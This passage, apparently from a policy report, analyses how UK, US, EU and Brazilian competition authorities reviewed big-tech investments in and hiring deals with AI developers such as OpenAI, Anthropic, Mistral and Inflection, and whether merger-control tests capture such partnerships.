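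The CMA first learned of Google's consultation rights in April 2024, while it was investigating Amazon. The rights were in a side letter whose first version dated from October 2022.

### Microsoft and Mistral

Mistral, a French developer, was the easiest of the four cases. Microsoft bought €15 million of a €120 million convertible bond issue. If it converted the bonds, it would own less than 1% of Mistral, with no board seat or special voting rights. Mistral also agreed to use Microsoft's cloud and offer its models there. But the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with Mistral AI* (2024) records that Microsoft supplied only a modest part of Mistral's computing power and that customers could get the models elsewhere, including from Amazon. The deal also fell outside merger control in Brazil in 2026, according to Vaithyanathan.

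The choice to examine such a small deal also drew criticism. MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* called the grounds for suspecting material influence "threadbare at best". It argued that a test based on dependency was vague enough to cast suspicion on almost any large technology company's investment in an AI developer, which could discourage such investment.

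### The stakes after the reviews

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft disclosed that it would hold about 27% of the shares, counting those that would exist if investors converted their other claims, and gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, as Vaithyanathan describes. In the UK a holding of that size would usually indicate material influence. Microsoft already had material influence over OpenAI, so the new stake would create a relevant merger situation only if it brought de facto control. Giving up the right of first refusal made such control less likely.

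The CMA removed the size of Google's stake in Anthropic from its published decision. According to court filings reported by *The New York Times* in March 2025, Google owned 14% and could own no more than 15%. Amazon brought its total investment in Anthropic to $8 billion by adding $4 billion in November 2024, two months after the CMA closed its Amazon case. Anthropic has since raised a great deal of money, so these figures are only a rough guide to its ownership in late 2026.

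The US Justice Department tried an approach that did not depend on control. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search. That November the department proposed, among other remedies, that Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search, including Anthropic. It withdrew the proposal in March 2025, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a changing field, and asked instead for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. A court could have ordered the sale without finding that Google influenced Anthropic, but this approach is available only against a company that has already lost a monopoly case.

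### Are the control tests too narrow?

Vaithyanathan argues that merger law focuses on discrete acquisitions of control, but companies gain power over AI developers gradually through partial stakes, computing contracts and access to senior managers. A few companies can hold such positions in most of the leading developers without crossing the merger threshold in any of them. The most likely funders for later entrants are then also the established firms' partners. A supplier of computing power may also learn about a competing developer's plans from that developer's usage. Companies can also design their deals to stay below a known threshold.

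She acknowledges that the main drawback of a wider test is that it would also cover ordinary investment. AI developers need large amounts of money and computing power, and the companies best able to provide both are often their competitors. If every such deal risked a long investigation, some developers might get less money or computing power, and the new rivals that the law is meant to protect would suffer most. The Mistral case partly supports this objection, since the CMA had to examine voting rights, cloud contracts and research plans before deciding that an investment worth less than 1% of the company did not count as a merger.

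The OpenAI case suggests that the debate focuses too much on the threshold. Microsoft had already crossed the lowest UK threshold in 2019. The four-month limit prevented a review, as did the rule that growing influence within one level does not count as a new merger. A lower threshold would have changed neither rule. A longer time limit, or a power to review large increases in influence, would fit that case better without exposing small passive investments to review. Either change would leave investors unsure for longer whether their deals were final, which is a problem when a start-up needs money quickly.

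The hybrid test, by contrast, would help the CMA review investments like Amazon's, but it came too late for the three decisions of 2024. The share of supply test requires the two companies to overlap in some category, whereas the hybrid test uses the share of only one of them. It can therefore cover a dominant firm's purchase of a small company that does not yet compete with it. If Amazon made the same investment today and had a third of the UK supply of any service, Anthropic's low turnover would no longer end the case. The CMA would have to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, and Google's case shows that it could well find that Amazon did not.

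The UK government has since proposed narrowing the other tests. Its January 2026 consultation, *Refining our competition regime*, was meant to make it clearer which mergers the CMA will investigate. According to Macfarlanes' *Refining the UK competition regime*, the government proposed to remove the open-ended wording that lets the CMA choose almost any basis for calculating shares of supply, and to limit material influence to a closed list of five factors. Another law firm, CMS, says in *Wide-ranging changes proposed to the UK mergers and markets regimes* that the CMA's broad reading of both tests has made it difficult for businesses to predict which deals it can review.

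The CMA welcomed the proposals as refinements and said that more fundamental changes were unnecessary. Cleary Gottlieb, a law firm that advises companies on mergers, said in its *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation* that the proposals did not go far enough. Keir Starmer's government, which ran the consultation, announced a Competition Reform Bill in the King's Speech of May 2026 and, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Pushing ahead*, intended to proceed broadly as planned. That government left office later that year, and officials were still analyzing the responses at the end of October.

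A closed list's effect on AI partnerships would depend largely on how it treated supply contracts. Microsoft had few votes and no seat on OpenAI's board, and much of its influence came from supplying computing power that OpenAI could not buy from anyone else.

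## Did the AI deals remove or weaken a future rival?

The CMA closed its cases on the OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral deals without judging their effect on competition. It did judge the effect of a deal in which Microsoft hired most of another start-up's staff without buying shares.

### Microsoft's deal with Inflection

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in 2022. The company built its own foundation models and a free chatbot called Pi, which it promoted for its emotional intelligence. On March 19, 2024, Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. They turned out to be almost the whole team. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) describes the agreements that accompanied the job offers:

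- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive license to Inflection's intellectual property.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It enlarged a credit line that it had already given Inflection.
- It agreed that some of the people it had hired would give Inflection technical support for a while.

The published decision omits the sums, which press reports put at about $650 million. Inflection kept Pi but shifted toward selling AI to businesses. Five months later, it announced a limit on free use of Pi to save computing power. This kind of deal is called a reverse acqui-hire: a large firm hires most of a start-up's team and licenses its technology but leaves the company in existence.

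UK merger law applies when a company gains control of an "enterprise", which means all or part of the activities of a business. Microsoft argued that it had only hired people from Inflection. It said that each employee had decided individually whether to move, that no offer depended on how many others accepted, and that Inflection still owned its products. Microsoft also said it had no use for a second chatbot besides its own, Copilot.

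Using a test from the UK Supreme Court, the CMA asked whether Microsoft had gained more than it could have by hiring people and buying assets separately, and whether the extra value came from those people and assets having worked together before. It decided that both were true. Models and chatbots soon become obsolete unless people who understand them keep developing them, so the team was the core of the business. Microsoft had obtained a group that had shared know-how and established projects and could start work on Copilot at once. The CMA considered this enough to make the team an enterprise even without the license.

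The ruling stops companies from avoiding merger control by hiring another company's staff instead of buying the company, at least when nearly all the staff move. It is less clear how many people a company can hire before the law applies, because the CMA's guidance sets no minimum.

Inflection's UK turnover was too small for the turnover test, so the CMA used the share of supply test, which requires a combined share of at least 25%. It measured shares by UK visits to 14 chatbot websites in February 2024 and counted ChatGPT's visits as Microsoft's because Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI. Together, Microsoft, OpenAI and Inflection had 60–70% of the visits, but Inflection and Copilot each had no more than 5%. Without ChatGPT, Microsoft and Inflection would therefore have had at most 10%. The CMA was able to review the Inflection deal because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI,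 which the CMA had never reviewed as a merger.

### Why the CMA cleared it

The UK standard for harm to future competition is easier for a regulator to meet than the one the FTC failed to meet in the Within case. When merging companies are developing products that may compete closely in the future, the CMA does not have to show that those products were likely to launch or succeed. It can treat the loss of the development effort itself as harm. Still, on September 4, 2024, it found no realistic prospect of a substantial loss of competition in consumer chatbots or foundation models.

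Pi ranked tenth among the 14 chatbots and was much smaller than the ninth. Its share of visits hardly changed between January and April 2024, while many competitors grew. Microsoft regularly tracked other developers in its internal documents but seldom mentioned Inflection, and the CMA found no sign that Microsoft was responding to Inflection's plans. Competitors either treated Inflection as one developer among many or did not know it well enough to comment. Some thought emotional intelligence would matter more as chatbots improved, but several said that other chatbots had it too.

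Inflection's business product was at an even earlier stage. One potential customer had considered testing it but thought rivals were developing faster, and another saw nothing that made it stand out.

Some evidence did suggest that Inflection was a potential rival. The model behind its chatbot, Pi, performed about as well as many competitors' models on standard tests. Documents from a company whose name the CMA withheld contain a few references to Inflection as a potential competitor in artificial general intelligence, from late 2022 to mid-2023, though later ones stressed the differences between the two companies. Two competitors named Inflection's engineers and managers among its main strengths, and one also mentioned its independence from the large technology companies.

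The clearance is reasonable on this record, because Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral and others remained in the market and most were stronger than Inflection. But much of the evidence concerned Pi, whereas the CMA had based its jurisdiction on the value of the team. A chatbot's share of web visits is weak evidence of what its developers might build next. The CMA did consider this, and concluded that Inflection was not a strong innovator compared with its competitors. However, no outside company gave the CMA evidence on whether Pi could have become a stronger rival.

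Microsoft's motives are also hard to check. The CMA found that internal documents supported Microsoft's stated reasons "to an extent" but showed some additional motives, which the published decision omits.

Authorities could use the same reasoning to clear a series of such deals. Amazon hired Adept's leaders in June 2024, and Google hired Character.AI's in August. Both companies also licensed the start-ups' technology. If an authority looks at each start-up separately, it may find each time that enough other start-ups remain.

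### Reviews in other countries

The European Commission dropped its review of the Inflection deal in September 2024. The EU's highest court had limited its power to take cases from member states that could not review a deal themselves, and the seven countries that had referred the deal had withdrawn their requests. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Cartel Office said the deal counted as a merger under German law, but that Inflection had too little business in Germany for a review.

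Brazil's competition authority, CADE, had more room to act because it can order companies to notify a deal even when their turnover is below the usual thresholds. CADE's *Ata da 265ª Sessão Ordinária de Julgamento* (2026) records a unanimous vote on May 13, 2026, to give Microsoft and Inflection 30 days to notify their deal. José Levi, the commissioner in charge of the case, reasoned that an AI start-up's main assets are often its intellectual property and skilled staff, so the deal followed the economic logic of an ordinary acquisition.

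On the same day, CADE closed its case on Google's similar deal with Character.AI. It gave weight to the time that had passed, legal certainty and the limited practical use of a late review. It also opened inquiries into Google's deals with two other AI companies, Windsurf and Hume AI.

Brazil's competition authority opened its review of the Microsoft–Inflection deal in June, according to MLex's *Brazil opens review of Microsoft–Inflection AI deal* (2026). By July 16 it had cleared the deal without conditions, finding harm to competition unlikely, as Baumert reported in *Brazil clears Microsoft-Inflection AI deal after Tribunal required notification* (2026). A prohibition would have been hard to carry out because more than two years had passed since Microsoft hired Inflection's employees. The authority could have ordered Microsoft to end its license but could hardly have ordered the employees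 back to Inflection.

### The FTC's study of the partnerships

The OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships are much larger, and the most detailed public evidence about their possible effects comes from an FTC study. In January 2024 the agency ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to supply information under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it do so without accusing companies of a violation. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

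The three investors had received substantial equity or rights to profits, a share of revenue and, to varying degrees, rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. One developer could not release a new model on its own service before its investor's cloud offered it. The developers also had to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". According to public reports, Anthropic committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and $3 billion with Google. This spending limited the investors' risk. One investor calculated that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

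FTC staff identified three concerns:

1. **Access to inputs.** An investor that also sells computing power might have reason to limit what it supplies to its partner's competitors. The partnerships could also make skilled engineers harder for others to hire.
2. **Switching costs.** Contracts and technical barriers could make it difficult for a developer to move to another cloud or use several.
3. **Sensitive information.** The investors could see technical and financial information that other companies could not, and might use it to develop competing products.

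The third concern had the most direct support in the documents. At least one investor had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them. Engineers from one company sometimes worked inside the other, and one company described these engineers as the main channel for sharing technical knowledge. Such exchanges could weaken a developer by giving away part of its advantage, but they could also strengthen competition between models by helping the investor catch up.

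The documents also show how investors viewed building their own models. One investor saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, which suggests a temporary arrangement that would end with an additional competitor. In another set of documents, executives of a cloud company agreed that it made no sense to spend twice on generative AI when they had already invested in a developer, which suggests that the investment replaced a competing project. The FTC withheld the companies' names in both cases.

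FTC staff said they had not assessed whether anyone had broken the law. They had evidence only from the five companies, and judging the effect on competition would have required evidence from others in the market. Lina Khan, then the agency's chair, went further when she announced the findings, saying they showed that such partnerships could lock in developers, deprive start-ups of key inputs and reveal sensitive information.

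Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman days later, dissented in part, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak. He supported publishing the description of the partnerships but objected that the discussion of their possible effects was speculative. That objection was fair, since the staff themselves said the evidence could not establish those effects, but investigators can still use such a study to decide which documents to request next. Ferguson also warned against rushing to regulate AI, though he wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from blunting a competitive threat by controlling AI developers.

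### Did Microsoft cut its own AI projects because of OpenAI?

The FTC is also investigating Microsoft itself. Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that the agency had opened a broad antitrust investigation covering the company's cloud, software licensing and AI businesses. In March 2025, Bloomberg reported that the investigation had continued under Ferguson and that officials were examining why Microsoft had cut funding for its own AI projects after its deal with OpenAI.

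If the investment led Microsoft to drop projects that would have competed with OpenAI, the deal resembles a reverse killer acquisition. Even a minority stake can have this effect, because the investor bears part of the loss when its own product takes business from the company it partly owns.

Suppose a new model would earn Microsoft 10 and cost 9 to build. Of that 10, 6 would come from OpenAI and 4 from other companies or new customers. These numbers are invented, and for simplicity OpenAI saves no costs when it loses the business. Without a stake in OpenAI, Microsoft gains 1 and builds the model. With a 27% stake, it also loses 27% of the 6 that OpenAI loses, which is 1.62, so building the model leaves it 0.62 worse off.

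| Stake in OpenAI | Loss on the stake | Net gain from building the model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 14% | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 27% | 1.62 | −0.62 |
| 100% | 6 | −5 |

The decision changes at a stake of about 17%, a threshold unrelated to the level at which an investor gains control. An investor with no voting rights would have the same incentive, so the control tests described in the previous section can miss this kind of harm entirely.

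The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the model cost 8 instead of 9, Microsoft would build it even with a 27% stake. If OpenAI's costs fell by half of its lost revenue, the loss on Microsoft's stake would fall to 0.81 and the model would again be worth building. But Microsoft also earned money from OpenAI through cloud services and a share of revenue, and losing some of that would make a competing model less attractive. When Microsoft reportedly made the cuts, it had a capped claim on OpenAI's profits rather than a 27% stake. Press reports put the cap at $92 billion.

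The example also leaves out Microsoft's customers, who might gain from lower prices or a better product. If they would not gain, dropping the model would only save the cost of duplicating OpenAI's work.

### Microsoft's later models

Microsoft kept building its own models after it first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. In early 2020, it released Turing-NLG, a language model with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output). But it later relied on OpenAI's models for its most important AI products.

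Microsoft might have done so without any wish to protect its investment. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, warned in an email that the company was several years behind its competitors in large-scale machine learning. The email, which became public during the government's case against Google, suggests that Microsoft invested in OpenAI partly because it doubted it could catch up alone. If its own project was failing anyway, its loss would have harmed competition little. But the email also shows that Microsoft saw a strong need for such models, so it might have spent heavily on building its own if OpenAI had not been available.

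Microsoft resumed building large models with the team it had hired from Inflection. In August 2025 Suleyman's division released MAI-1-preview, which Microsoft called its first foundation model trained entirely in-house. In October a new agreement with OpenAI let Microsoft pursue artificial general intelligence on its own, which their earlier contract had restricted. In November Suleyman announced a team to work on "superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people.

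These efforts count against the claim that the investment permanently removed Microsoft as a developer. Microsoft's 27% stake in OpenAI did not stop it from working on its own models, perhaps because it did not want to depend on OpenAI. If having its own model improved Microsoft's bargaining position by 1 in the invented example, the loss of 0.62 would become a gain of 0.38. The hiring that removed Inflection as an independent company may therefore have made Microsoft a stronger competitor to OpenAI. The CMA could not give weight to that possibility because it treated Microsoft and OpenAI as one business.

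Microsoft's later models do not rule out the possibility that it would otherwise have built comparable models several years earlier. If so, customers lost that competition in the meantime. The restriction in the earlier contract may be better evidence of such a loss than the size of Microsoft's stake, because the restriction limited what Microsoft could do regardless of its financial incentives.

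In September 2026, Microsoft merged its versions of Copilot and stopped competing in personal assistants to concentrate on business customers, according to InfoMoney's *Microsoft unifica Copilot e aposta tudo no mercado corporativo de IA* (2026). ChatGPT now has one fewer competitor, and Microsoft profits from ChatGPT's success through its stake in OpenAI. But Copilot had few visitors in the UK even in early 2024, so Microsoft had an ordinary commercial reason to withdraw.

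Section 7 of the Clayton Act covers the purchase of any part of another company's shares, except purchases made solely for investment, so a US case would not have to start with the question of control. The FTC would still have to show what Microsoft would have built without the deal. Unlike Meta in virtual reality fitness, Microsoft had already developed relevant products, so the agency could look for budgets, technical results and the reasons managers gave for the cuts. Evidence that Microsoft cut funding for a promising project because the project would hurt OpenAI would be much stronger than evidence of the incentive alone.

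In February 2026, Bloomberg reported that the FTC had sent demands for information to Microsoft's competitors. As of early December 2026, the agency does not appear to have sued Microsoft or announced the end of the investigation.
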